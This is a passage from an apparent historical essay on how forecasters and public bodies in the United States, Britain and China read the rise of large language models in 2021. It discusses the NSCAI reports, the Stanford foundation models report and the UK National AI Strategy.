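Forecasters have since improved, at least at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a group's predictions for several benchmarks with the 2025 results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the group's forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low. These forecasters had several years of fast progress to learn from, which nobody had in 2021.

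### Kokotajlo's scenario

The most accurate long forecast of 2021 came from outside both groups that officials normally consult. Daniel Kokotajlo was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small institute concerned with the dangers of AI. In August 2021 he posted a story called "What 2026 Looks Like". He imagined 2022 in as much detail as he could, then imagined each later year through 2026 on the assumption that the previous years had gone as he described.

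In his scenario for 2022, companies fine-tune models of about GPT-3's size into chatbots, which people enjoy and intellectuals consider shallow. In 2023 the excitement becomes "insane", and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. By 2025 developers have lost interest in making models bigger and want them to work for longer before answering. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious work.

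Kokotajlo got the order of events right, and most of his dates were close. ChatGPT arrived in November 2022 and reasoning models in late 2024. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be for a company with a model that predicts text well, and then what the next step after that would be. He thought he had been lucky with the exact years.

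He also made mistakes about the technology and the industry. He expected no substantially bigger models in 2024, but some appeared. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by then, but they were late. In his story, an AI system first matched experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and grew into the AI assistants of 2026. A program played Diplomacy well in 2022, though only against people who did not know it was a program, and developers built the assistants by training on coding, mathematics and web research instead. The United States limited chip exports to China in 2022, about two years earlier than in his story.

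Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Daniel Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 forecast before listing exceptions, but the post was written to launch his next forecast. Early in 2025, a more careful reader checked 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong, though he spent only about an hour and relied mostly on his own impressions. Even so, the forecast held up longer than most detailed stories, which usually go wrong within a year or two.

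People now read Kokotajlo's story because it came true, and nobody collects the scenarios of 2021 that failed. An official that August had no obvious way to tell the story from intelligent science fiction. But Kokotajlo later recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had found it about right. So by the middle of 2021, a future that nearly everyone else would have thought fantastic seemed ordinary to at least some people inside the leading companies. A government could have asked them, though it would have had to allow for their interest in talking up their own work.

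People who were enthusiastic about AI could still get the details wrong. One person who replied to the story with his own list of predictions guessed that by 2024 chatbots would diagnose illnesses better than nearly all doctors, and that the best systems that year would score about 40% on the MATH benchmark. The best systems had already passed that score in 2022.

### Forecasts of social effects

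A government could not have learned from the test questions in Steinhardt's contest how many people would use a language model or what they would do with it. Kokotajlo tried to predict both, with mixed results. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly by 2026. That would have seemed extravagant in 2021, but it turned out to be too low, since more than a billion people now use AI.

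His worst mistake was about propaganda. In the story, governments and political movements train models to persuade people, measure the effect and use the results to improve the models. By 2026 the internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and software, and American Mormons run a Christian one with its own email service and payment system. Very little of this happened. Some political factions gathered on separate social networks, but AI was not the cause.

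Kokotajlo is not sure why he was wrong. He told Collier that he first blamed slow adoption by governments and parties, but later doubted that explanation. He also said the effect might be large but hidden, because people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. Collier pointed out that in 2021 even people sceptical about AI in general expected it to flood the world with misinformation.

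Officials had heard more about propaganda than about any other social effect of language models, starting with OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. Someone who planned around the best forecast of 2021 would have concentrated more on propaganda than on the schools, offices and software companies where people actually began to use the models.

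## March 2021: the American commission that cited GPT-3

In March 2021 a commission created by the US Congress cited the GPT-3 paper and wrote that few people had foreseen such systems. It then forecast that AI research would mostly pursue other methods over the next decade. Senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sat on the commission, so a lack of contact with the industry does not explain the forecast.

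### The commissioners

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act for the 2019 financial year to advise on how the United States should develop AI to meet its security and defence needs. Its work included forecasting, since the act listed "the future evolution of AI" among the subjects to examine, according to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report.

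Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman. Andrew Moore ran AI for Google's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a head of research at Microsoft, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, had directed the research agency of the US intelligence services.

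Google had invented the Transformer and built BERT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. Nobody from OpenAI was on the commission, but Horvitz could presumably have phoned OpenAI's researchers.

The commission also consulted widely. By its own count, commissioners and staff took part in hundreds of discussions, and they put more than 700 pages of drafts online for public comment. The commission could not claim, as a ministry in a small country might, that it knew nobody who built these systems.

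### The interim report of November 2019

NSCAI published its *Interim Report* on 4 November 2019 and presented it at a conference in Washington the next day. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on the day of the conference. Neither the report's main text nor its technical appendix mentions GPT-2 or language models.

Several of the ideas behind GPT-2 appear, but separately. Self-supervised learning is in a list of technologies that more federal money could advance. Few-shot learning is described as a way to recognise objects from a handful of examples. Sharing pre-trained models is treated as a purchasing problem, because a buyer who trains a model further on its own data needs something closer to a maintenance contract than an ordinary sale.

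NSCAI presented language processing itself mainly as a threat. It warned that the technology could help write emotional messages aimed at small groups of voters, and it cited a newspaper story from that October about fake news written by AI. The House Intelligence Committee had viewed GPT-2 in much the same way in June.

The commission expected narrow AI systems to work alongside people for the "foreseeable future". It saw a growing consensus that the machine learning of the day had significant limits and that "new fundamental approaches will be needed". It drew this from the 20-year plan in which American computer scientists had proposed a public database of facts. The commission was writing six months before GPT-3, and this was a fair summary of professional opinion at the time.

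### What the commission wrote about GPT-3

NSCAI's final report appeared on 1 March 2021 and ran to 756 pages, according to TWZ's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). Its chapter on the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, describes two waves of AI. In the first, people wrote down knowledge for machines to reason with. In the second, engineers trained models on examples for "specific problem domains". GPT-3 did not fit well into either wave, since OpenAI had trained it on general text and it performed tasks that nobody had trained it for.

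The commission then called the future difficult to forecast. It wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose", and cited the GPT-3 paper in a footnote. The claim was fair for 2016, when AI researchers gave even odds that a machine would write a good high-school essay by 2026.

NSCAI also correctly saw "no AI slowdown in sight", because investment in AI companies had risen remarkably in five years and the world was spending more on research than ever before. The commission cited the GPT-3 paper only for the quality of GPT-3's prose, but the paper contained more specific evidence, since it showed accuracy rising over eight sizes of model.

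NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), released in January, has a table of current uses of AI that shows closer knowledge of GPT-3. The entry for language lists answering questions, writing "based on context clues" and generating computer code from descriptions. It cites the GPT-3 paper and a news story about a developer who used an OpenAI tool to make an app that builds websites from descriptions of how they should work. So about five months before GitHub announced Copilot, the commission had noticed that language models could write code.

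But language is only one of six areas in the table. Examples from the others include crop yields, self-adjusting traffic lights and cameras that spot sick livestock. Nothing in the table suggests that the language system was a different kind of system from the rest, or that one model might do the work listed in several rows.

### A contradiction in the footnotes

In a footnote in the final chapter, NSCAI wrote that "today's statistical machine learning" learned to solve narrow tasks, did not generalise to related problems and needed large amounts of labelled data. Two notes later it cited the paper on GPT-3, a model that had learned from unlabelled text and could do dozens of tasks. Both notes were already in the January draft.

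The commission could reply that it was describing machine learning in general, and most systems in use in early 2021 did have these limitations. The list was accurate for an official deciding what the Pentagon could buy that year, but it was a poor basis for a ten-year forecast, which depends more on the newest systems than on typical ones.

The same problem affects the draft's discussion of general AI. NSCAI said people differ from machines in learning without labelled examples, applying skills from one task to another, and reasoning with a great deal of common sense. GPT-3 already did the first, and it did the second well enough to surprise many researchers. Only common sense was still clearly missing, as its trouble with questions about cheese in a fridge had shown. Yet the draft puts breakthroughs towards more general AI "decades away".

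### The decade the commission expected

In the final text, NSCAI predicted that the next decade of AI research would probably center on efforts "to incorporate existing knowledge", find new ways of learning, and make systems more robust, general and trustworthy. It put cooperation between people and machines at the forefront, along with hybrid methods, better training and AI that can explain its decisions.

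The draft gives more detail about these expectations:

- **Hybrid methods.** Researchers would combine different kinds of AI. In neuro-symbolic systems, for example, a neural network works together with a program that manipulates explicit symbols. The commission cited a 2020 paper by Gary Marcus, who had long argued for this approach.
- **Learning from less data.** Systems would need fewer labelled examples, partly because engineers could generate artificial ones by simulation.
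- **Human-machine teaming.** People would learn when to delegate to a machine and when to trust it, and groups of machines would learn to work together.
- **Explainability.** Progress in common-sense reasoning would help systems account for their decisions and help people detect bias.

These were sensible things for a military adviser to want. NSCAI had pointed out in 2019 that an intelligence agency may have only a few pictures of the object it is looking for. An operator in combat also has to know when to trust a machine. To some extent, the commission was predicting that researchers would work on what its readers needed.

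It was more accurate about the goals than the methods. Foundation models greatly reduced the need for labelled examples by learning from enormous amounts of unlabelled text. They also made AI more general without anyone first supplying a structured store of human knowledge. Neuro-symbolic systems did not become the main line of research, although supporters of hybrid methods can fairly say that today's models often rely on conventional programs to calculate or check their answers.

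NSCAI's draft mentions research on systems that could summarise complicated material and hold a human-like conversation, and calls this a critical part of the next generation of human-AI teaming. Someone who had connected that sentence with the GPT-3 entry in the table could have predicted the AI assistants of a few years later, but the commission seems to have treated the two as separate subjects.

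NSCAI's main example of future progress in language was also an old one. In the final chapter of its report, the commission looked forward to instant translation of languages with little training data. It imagined people correcting the software's mistakes as they talked, and cited a Carnegie Mellon project described at a 1997 workshop.

### Seeing a signal and reading it differently

A government that never hears of a result needs better sources, such as staff who read technical papers or regular briefings from companies. The commission already had good sources, and it would probably have learned little from another briefing on GPT-3, because it knew that the model wrote remarkably well. It needed someone to ask what would follow if the next two models improved as much as the last two had.

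The GPT-3 paper reported findings about the quality of the model's prose and the effect of model size. Anyone could judge the prose by reading a page of it, but to appreciate the effect of size, a reader had to compare scores across models and judge whether the trend would continue. The commission used the finding about prose but, at least in its forecast, not the one about size.

The commission's chapter gives no estimate of the chance that larger language models would keep gaining abilities. The aviation analysts of 1999 had at least assessed the possibility of a suicide hijacking before they judged it unlikely.

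The draft shows that the commissioners were confident they had missed nothing important. NSCAI wrote that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise" and that the commission could warn the country in advance "rather than explain why previous warnings were ignored". NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* is more modest and acknowledges that people still had much to discover about AI and its uses.

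Their own expertise partly explains why the companies' representatives did not press the case for scale. Horvitz wrote or co-wrote all six papers that the draft cites on human-machine teaming. The final chapter announces an "age of deployed AI" and quotes a 2019 article in which Moore wrote that the question was no longer how the technology worked but "what it can do for you". These commissioners knew a great deal about putting AI to use. The people who expected most from larger models were a small group, and senior staff at Google or Microsoft did not necessarily belong to it.

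The commission also considered adoption the harder problem. NSCAI expected many of the most important effects to come from existing algorithms, some more than ten years old. That was a reasonable view of government departments that struggled to share data or buy software, but it made new research seem less urgent than using the past decade's results, which the Pentagon had yet to do.

### Did the experts think the same?

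The commission could argue that it reported what experts believed. For its sentence on the next decade, NSCAI cited AI Debate 2, an online discussion that Marcus hosted in December 2020. Many of the speakers wanted AI to draw on human knowledge, reasoning or the study of the mind, so the forecast followed the discussion fairly closely.

A wider search would probably have produced a similar answer, although the choice of a debate hosted by the best-known critic of pure deep learning looks one-sided. Few respondents in the 2022 survey of language researchers thought that scaling would be enough, and the Stanford panel of September 2021 also stressed the limits of language models. The 15 commissioners also had to agree on a text, which made it hard to adopt a minority view of the science.

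This defence works for the forecast, since experts disagreed about what GPT-3 understood and how far its successors would go. It does not excuse the footnote on labelled data, because experts did not dispute whether OpenAI had labelled GPT-3's training text.

Expecting hybrid methods was reasonable given what people knew in March 2021, but offering no serious alternative forecast was a mistake, and agreement among experts also doesn't excuse it. The commission had just written that few people would have predicted GPT-3, so it had reason to doubt the experts' next prediction as well. Richard Sutton, who had argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods win as computing gets cheaper, spoke at the debate the commission cited. The commission could easily have added a paragraph on what the country should do if he was right.

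### Advice that did not depend on the forecast

Much of the commission's practical advice was useful whichever method succeeded, because neural networks of every kind need chips. In 2019 NSCAI recommended export controls on the machines that make advanced chips. About 90% of that industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so together the three countries could restrict the supply. The commission warned that acting alone would hurt American companies without much effect on the country's rivals. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had a separate heading for hardware, and the commission warned in its 2021 draft that the United States depended on Asian factories for the most advanced chips.

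The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added controls in 2023. *Generative AI*, a 2023 review by the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), reported that most large Chinese models still ran on American-designed chips and that Chinese systems appeared to be at least a few months behind American ones. The controls were too recent to explain much of that gap, and SCSP also blamed censorship and a shortage of Chinese training text. Still, restricting chips had by then become one of the few ways a government could slow a rival's language models, and the commission had identified it four years earlier.

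The commission was also right about computing power for researchers. In 2019 it proposed that government and companies jointly provide cloud computing to people working on AI. In the draft, it warned that the cost of the most advanced research was shutting out universities and smaller firms. The final report called for $40 billion to expand AI research and open it to more people, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Congress had already adopted some of the commission's recommendations in the defence act for 2021, which also provided for a task force to plan a national computing resource for researchers.

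The advice was good because it did not require the government to predict which research would matter most. A university with enough computing power could train a language model, test someone else's or work on something else. A sceptical legislator might still have wondered whether the advice served the interests of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which all sold cloud computing.

A better forecast would have helped more with choices specific to language models, such as which agencies should try them first, what work to test them on and how to check their answers. These preparations were cheap compared with a chip factory, but they made little sense to anyone who thought of GPT-3 as one application among many.

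### The successor body in 2023

Schmidt chaired SCSP, and Work was on its board of advisers. Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive, and four more people from NSCAI's *Staff List* appear among SCSP's staff. Moore helped lead the task force behind the 2023 report. So the later account of language models came largely from people who had worked on the earlier one.

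SCSP's new report called large language models a "step change" in AI's capabilities and a "fundamentally different and promising path" for its development. It said they might be a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, which was increasingly coming "into view", and that extremely powerful capabilities could arrive within five years. The commission's draft of January 2021 had put breakthroughs towards general AI decades away. SCSP also predicted that historians would see 2023 as the beginning of the AI era, though the commission had said in 2019 that the country had already "entered the age of AI".

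The commissioners reasonably changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT gain 100 million users and GPT-4 do well in university entrance exams, so the change does not prove that they should have known better in 2021. However, GPT-3 was already on the "fundamentally different" path by then, and the commission had cited the GPT-3 paper.

By 2023 the staff were also using the chatbots ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to help summarise research, brainstorm text and look for weaknesses in their report's argument.

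## August and September 2021: the Stanford report and the British strategy

In March 2021 the American commission had no category that fitted GPT-3, so it listed the model as one application among several. Researchers at Stanford University supplied a category in mid-August, when they published "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models". On 22 September the British government published a ten-year plan for AI that does not mention foundation models, large language models or GPT-3. Although this looks like the clearest miss of the period, the government also ordered a review of the country's computing power and promised to follow AI progress more closely, and someone worried about such models would have asked for both.

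### A name for what had happened

In their critical reply, *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis (2021) counted 32 faculty members and 117 other researchers and students behind the Stanford report. The group included the computer scientist Percy Liang, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the legal scholar Daniel Ho. The 212-page report has chapters on health care, law, education, inequality and misuse as well as on the technology, so many officials could have turned straight to their own ministry's subject.

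Bommasani and colleagues considered several existing names. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" describe a technique and mean little to people outside the field. "General-purpose model" conveys the range of uses but suggests a finished product. They chose "foundation" because such a model is incomplete until someone adapts it, and because whatever people build on it depends on its soundness, though they admitted they did not know how sound these models were.

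They summed up the change in two words. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from its training and not from anyone's design. Homogenization means that many applications come to rest on the same few components. In their history of AI, both had increased in stages:

| Stage | What the system works out from data | What applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to get from features that people have chosen to an answer | The learning method |
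| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features as well | The network design |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Abilities such as picking up a task from a prompt | The trained model itself |

(Features are the patterns a system uses to decide, such as the edges in a picture.)

Together, the two trends can spread unforeseen flaws to many systems. Nobody can list a model's abilities or flaws in advance if nobody designed them. If a hospital adapts a model to summarise notes and a bank adapts the same model to sort complaints, both may inherit the same prejudice, though neither introduced it. Bommasani and colleagues called heavy reliance on a few such models "risky business".

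The Stanford report therefore called for warning labels on research models that were unfit for use, and for much more rigorous testing and auditing of models that affected people's lives. It included policymakers among those who had to find out whether foundation models could be trusted. It also warned that a foundation model's effects are harder to judge than those of a particular system on particular users, because other people may adapt the model to uses nobody has thought of.

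Officials had few places to see such a model at work, because companies mostly used them to improve existing products. Google's search engine had 4 billion users, but probably few noticed when it began to use BERT. GitHub's Copilot, announced in June 2021, was much easier to notice. It suggested lines of code as a programmer typed, using OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that had been trained further on code. In July, OpenAI reported that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

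Copilot was a limited preview and its suggestions were often wrong, but it showed that a text model with some extra training could do part of a skilled, well-paid job. This should have interested the British government in particular, because it was planning to train and recruit more software engineers.

### The critics

Some critics objected to the name. At a Stanford workshop on the report, Jitendra Malik, a leading computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air". In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) wrote that he liked the idea of training one big model and fine-tuning it, and that his own group had helped to pioneer it for images in 2014. But he rejected the suggestion that language models could be the basis for AI as a whole. He held that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and that a model trained only on text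 lacks that grounding.

After more than 40 years in AI, Malik also thought researchers focused too much on the leading method of the day and overlooked the next big idea. He thought it made sense for Google, Facebook and Microsoft to invest in language models but wanted universities to try many approaches.

Marcus and Davis were harsher in an essay that the online magazine The Gradient published on 11 September. It lists failures that they thought no real foundation could have. A vision model mistook an apple for an iPod because the apple had a piece of paper reading "iPod" stuck to it. BERT completed "A robin is not a" with "bird". When a group tried GPT-3 as a medical adviser, the model told a test patient who asked about suicide to go ahead. Marcus and Davis wanted anything called a foundation to be as reliable as an operating system, which developers can build a web browser on because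 it almost never fails.

They also pointed out that AI's most famous victories, at chess-like games, poker and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had come from specialised systems, and they considered the practical effect of foundation models modest outside translation and web search. They proposed converting 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner as a test. Apple's assistant Siri could look up the rate and multiply, but a foundation model was bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database. Developers have since connected language models to calculators and search engines, so this obstacle was less fundamental than it looked, though the complaint about erratic mistakes has held up better.

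Near the end of their essay, Marcus and Davis conceded that they expected large pre-trained models to figure prominently in AI for the near future and to matter commercially "for some time to come". So people who disagreed completely about whether these models led towards general intelligence agreed that businesses would use them. For a government, this was the most useful point in the essay, because a ministry could have planned for the models without taking a side.

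The argument had also reached Britain, where the London technology investor Matt Clifford wrote about the critics' new essay in his newsletter, Thoughts in Between. He had already written about foundation models and GPT-3 several times.

### What the British government wrote

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) aims to invest in what AI needs, spread its benefits to every sector and region, and govern it well. It comes closest to discussing foundation models in a list of the past decade's developments, which includes "compute-intensive models" and the routine use of "vision, speech, and language modelling". Elsewhere it names GLUE and SQuAD, two tests of language understanding, among the challenges that had helped researchers make progress. Neither passage suggests that one language model might do many different jobs.

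The government's showcase was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had announced its success in November 2020, and in July 2021 it released the code and more than 350,000 predicted structures, including those for all human proteins. The example suited a British minister because a London company had solved a problem that had occupied biologists for 50 years and had given the results away. But AlphaFold does one scientific job, so it also fitted the older picture of AI as a collection of separate systems.

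DeepMind published its language model Gopher that December, less than three months after the strategy, and must have been working on it for some time. Officials who visited the company to discuss proteins could have asked about language models too, though DeepMind might not have told them much.

The drafters seem to have had better information than they used. In a footnote, the UK Government cites Stanford's AI Index of March 2021 for Britain's rank in research citations. The same volume explained to non-specialists what GPT-3 was and how it improved with size. Somebody may have looked up only the ranking, but it is hard to argue that the facts about GPT-3 were out of the drafters' reach.

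The omission mattered most in the chapter on regulation. In 2018 the government had decided to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance. In 2021 it still saw good reasons for this, including that a general law on AI would leave the details to be settled separately for each use and each kind of harm. Relying on existing regulators works well for a program that reads X-rays, but less well for a model that a hospital, a bank and a school have each adapted, because each regulator sees one product and nobody is responsible for the underlying model.

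The government worried that its approach could lead to contradictory rules, overlapping duties and problems that might "fall between the gaps". It promised to reconsider the whole approach in a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) in early 2022, with rules for all sectors as one option. A paragraph on foundation models would have given the government a concrete reason to consider that option.

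### Computing power and "more general AI"

The government's view of computing was close to that of people who believed in scale. It called access to computing power a dominant trend in the AI breakthroughs of the past decade and linked to OpenAI's 2018 post on the subject. It acknowledged that a recent official report had found Britain's large-scale computing behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and that the gap between large companies and researchers was growing. The government's AI policy team, the Office for AI, and the national research funding agency had six months to review the country's computing needs. The government was also reviewing its semiconductor policy.

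The British government was also more open-minded about general AI than most governments. The strategy notes that people had been promising great advances "about 20 years away" since the 1950s, but the government resolved to take seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence and "more general AI". The latter phrase allowed for systems between a chess program and a human mind, which the White House's 2016 division of AI into narrow and general had not. The government expected AI to cause upheaval long before any system "wakes up", and treated the subject as a matter of national security.

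Several of its other plans suited language models well:

- Within six months, officials would set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning, meaning a regular search for early signs of change, to make the government more aware of AI safety.
- The government would take "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI".
- It would consult on whether copyright should protect works that AI generates, and on making it easier to use copyrighted material in AI development.

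The copyright questions are central to a model that learns from other people's writing and then produces its own. The promise to monitor progress was vaguer, with no team, budget or list of things to measure. The government did announce indicators, but these were to track its own progress in carrying out the strategy.

The British strategy contained much of what a government needed to notice language models, but it did not show that anyone in government had noticed them. The drafters may have considered GPT-3 too specific for a document meant to last ten years, although they included AlphaFold, which is just as specific.

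### The advice of the AI Council

The government drew on the advice of the AI Council, a committee of experts from industry, universities and the public sector. The council prepared its *AI Roadmap* (2021) between June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper appeared, and January 2021. More than 450 people commented on it, according to the trade association techUK's *AI Council publish AI Roadmap report*.

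The AI Council named natural language processing, along with vision and speech, as a field in which machine learning had led to great advances. It attributed these advances to increases "by factors of a million or more" in training data, network size and computing power, together with changes to mostly old algorithms. Someone who believed in the importance of scale could have given the same explanation, so it is odd that the Council's chapters on research, skills and data do not mention language models.

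The Council hardly used this explanation when it looked ahead. It expected some of the next generation of AI to need much smaller datasets. It wanted the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to help Britain "leap-frog" current machine learning by working on small data, links between computers and the brain, and AI that can explain itself. Its proposed "moonshot" projects included explainable AI and a network of digital twins, detailed computer models of real things such as power grids.

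There was a respectable case for this. The Council wrote that Britain could not compete equally in every part of the economy, and a medium-sized country has an interest in methods that don't require the largest computers. Malik would also have approved of universities that looked beyond the leading method. But the case has a weakness, which is that a technology can suit a country without being likely to arrive. The American commission's forecast of March 2021 has the same weakness.

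The Council gave sounder advice when it told the government to provide researchers with large-scale computing and to "be adaptable to disruption". It did not call for a national effort on large language models until December 2022, in the memo *The UK Large Language Models Opportunity*. The government had appointed the Council to advise it, so if it relied on that advice in 2021, much of the responsibility for the gap lies with the Council.

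### A proposal to measure progress

At the end of August 2021, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments collect their own data on AI instead of relying on occasional meetings with experts. Whittlestone and Clark compared this to governments' use of figures for inflation or road traffic. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who had given Congress the written account of GPT-2, had moved to Anthropic, a new AI company.

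"Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a task, and monitoring as repeating the measurement to track changes. The paper suggested that governments follow test scores, numbers of research papers, the computing power and data used in training, the cost of large experiments, the spread of AI through the economy, and cases of harm. It cited the scaling laws as a sign that some progress was predictable. It also said that a language model's potential for benefit and harm was directly related to computing power, so a government could get early warning by watching who was using a lot of it.

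The American government was already doing this for facial recognition. In 2019 its standards institute, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 extra pages of analysis on how their accuracy differed between groups of people. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like these to run continuously and cover more kinds of AI. Governments could have tested language models the same way without any new science, although choosing the tests would have been harder.

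Most of the figures such a team would have needed in September 2021 were public:

| Indicator | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Research papers | Computer vision accounted for 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020; robotics and machine learning had grown fastest since 2015 |
| Training compute | About 0.09 petaflop/s-days for the Transformer of 2017 and about 3,600 for GPT-3, roughly 40,000 times as much |
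| Training text | 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3 |
| Test scores | Above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, since January 2021; about 44% on the MMLU exam; 6.9% on MATH |
| Developers | Huawei, Naver and AI21 Labs had followed OpenAI with models of more than 100 billion parameters |
| Products | Google's search engine, Copilot and programs built on GPT-3 |

The indicators conflicted. A team that counted papers would have told ministers to watch computer vision and robotics, while one that tracked computing power would have put language models first. Systems from Microsoft and Google passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE less than two years after the test was released, which suggested rapid progress, but the low score on MATH suggested that serious reasoning was far away. Steinhardt's forecasters had much of this information that month and still badly underestimated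 the next year's scores. The government therefore could not have learned from monitoring how capable the models were about to become.

The American commission had judged GPT-3 by the quality of its prose and paid little attention to the effect of a model's size. A team that recorded each new model in the same spreadsheet would have found that effect hard to overlook. By September 2021 the team could have told ministers, without making a forecast, that spending on these models was rising very fast, that companies in several countries were building them, and that the same kind of model was already answering searches and writing code.

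Whittlestone and Clark's suggested pilot projects include competitions to test vision systems and industrial robots, a survey of bias in datasets and a count of harmful incidents, but none on language models. A government that had followed the list exactly might not have looked at language models in its first year. They also thought that a government should look only at what an ordinary customer could buy and should not seek companies' secrets. An official following that rule could have applied to use GPT-3, but could not have learned about Gopher until DeepMind announced it.

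*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and recommends that governments make developers report their systems' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware. It also cautions that standard tests often miss the abilities that matter. Researchers were still urging governments to track AI capabilities five years later, which suggests that the task was harder, or less attractive to governments, than it looked in 2021.

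The proposal probably reached people close to the British government before the strategy came out. Whittlestone and Clark thank Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, and Ghazi Ahamat, who had written for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, for discussions and comments on drafts. The government's promise of more "precise and timely" monitoring sounds much like Whittlestone and Clark's complaint that officials lacked detailed and timely information, though this doesn't prove that the proposal influenced the strategy. If it did, the government kept the general idea but left out the list of indicators.

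### Was five weeks enough?

The AI Council had called for a national strategy in January 2021, and the government published one in September. The Stanford report came out in mid-August, when many officials are on holiday, near the end of about eight months' work on the strategy. A new programme for language models would have needed money from the Treasury and agreement between departments, which nobody could reasonably expect in five weeks.

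The government had time to add a new paragraph, since it was still changing the text in September. The strategy refers to a consultation on data protection that the government had "published earlier this month". Nadine Dorries, one of the two ministers who signed the foreword, took up her post only on 15 September, a week before publication. These are weak precedents for adding a paragraph on language models, because the government knew about its own consultation well in advance, and a new minister's signature is easier to agree on than a new claim about technology. But the strategy already had a box on AlphaFold, and a similar box on language models would not have committed anyone to any spending.

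There had also been warnings before the Stanford report. When the strategy came out, the GPT-3 paper was 16 months old, the AI Index that the drafters cited had been out for six months, and Copilot had been public for nearly three. In August, the Stanford group mainly added a name for the models and an explanation of why they belonged together. An agreed name makes policy easier to write, but "large language model" was already in use and would have done well enough.

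Officials also had a second chance, because the review of computing needs and the White Paper on regulation were both still to come. They could have asked the reviewers whether a British university would be able to train a model of GPT-3's size, and used the White Paper to address who should be responsible for a fault in a model that several industries share.

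## 2021: public bodies that acted on large language models before ChatGPT

The British government left language models out of its plan in September 2021. By then, publicly funded researchers in China, France, Spain and Sweden were already working on such models, so some people in government could have known about them. It is harder to establish what the funders expected from this work. A year before ChatGPT, officials in Brussels drafted a rule on AI systems with many uses that would have exempted most of those systems.

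| Project | Date | Public support | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0, China | June 2021 | A government-funded institute that received $53.3 million in 2018 and 2019 | 1.75 trillion parameters |
| BigScience, France | Begun in 2021; model released in July 2022 | Computing time worth about €3 million | 176 billion parameters |
| MarIA, Spain | July 2021 | The National Library's web archive and time on a public supercomputer | Under 1 billion parameters |
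| GPT-SW3, Sweden | Begun in 2021; first version described in 2022 | A national AI centre and a university supercomputer | 3.5 billion parameters in the first version |
| Research-resource task force, United States | June 2021 | A 12-member committee | None |

### Beijing

Wu Dao 2.0 came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute. Coco Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that it could simulate conversation, write poems, understand pictures and produce recipes, and that more than 100 scientists had worked on it. The academy called it the largest model in the world. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 and slightly more than Google's Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion.

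Comparing the parameter counts of Wu Dao 2.0 and Switch Transformer with GPT-3's is misleading, however. Both models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text, while GPT-3 uses all its parameters every time. Models with experts can therefore have far more parameters without needing more computing power.

The Beijing government gave the academy 340 million yuan in 2018 and 2019, according to VentureBeat. The money paid for all the academy's research and came before GPT-3, so it is weak evidence of what officials thought of language models. But it gave Beijing a staffed institute by the time the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020. The academy started the Wu Dao project that October. It presented a first version early in 2021, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, and the much larger one in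 June.

People connected with the project gave several reasons for it. In January 2021, researchers said it could help citizens deal with the bureaucracy, including Beijing's motor vehicle office, according to *Large Language Models for Chinese*. Tang Jie, who led the work, spoke of a grander aim, which was to build machines that think like humans (Analytics India Magazine, *Wu Dao 2.0*). The state-run Global Times presented the launch as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI, the goal of the 2017 national plan (*Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model*, 2021). Du (2021) reported in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that senior people at the academy believed they were in a race with OpenAI.

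Much of this looks like imitation, but to imitate GPT-3 within five months, someone at a publicly funded institute had to read the paper, understand why it mattered and find the computers. Few ministries elsewhere had anyone who had read the paper.

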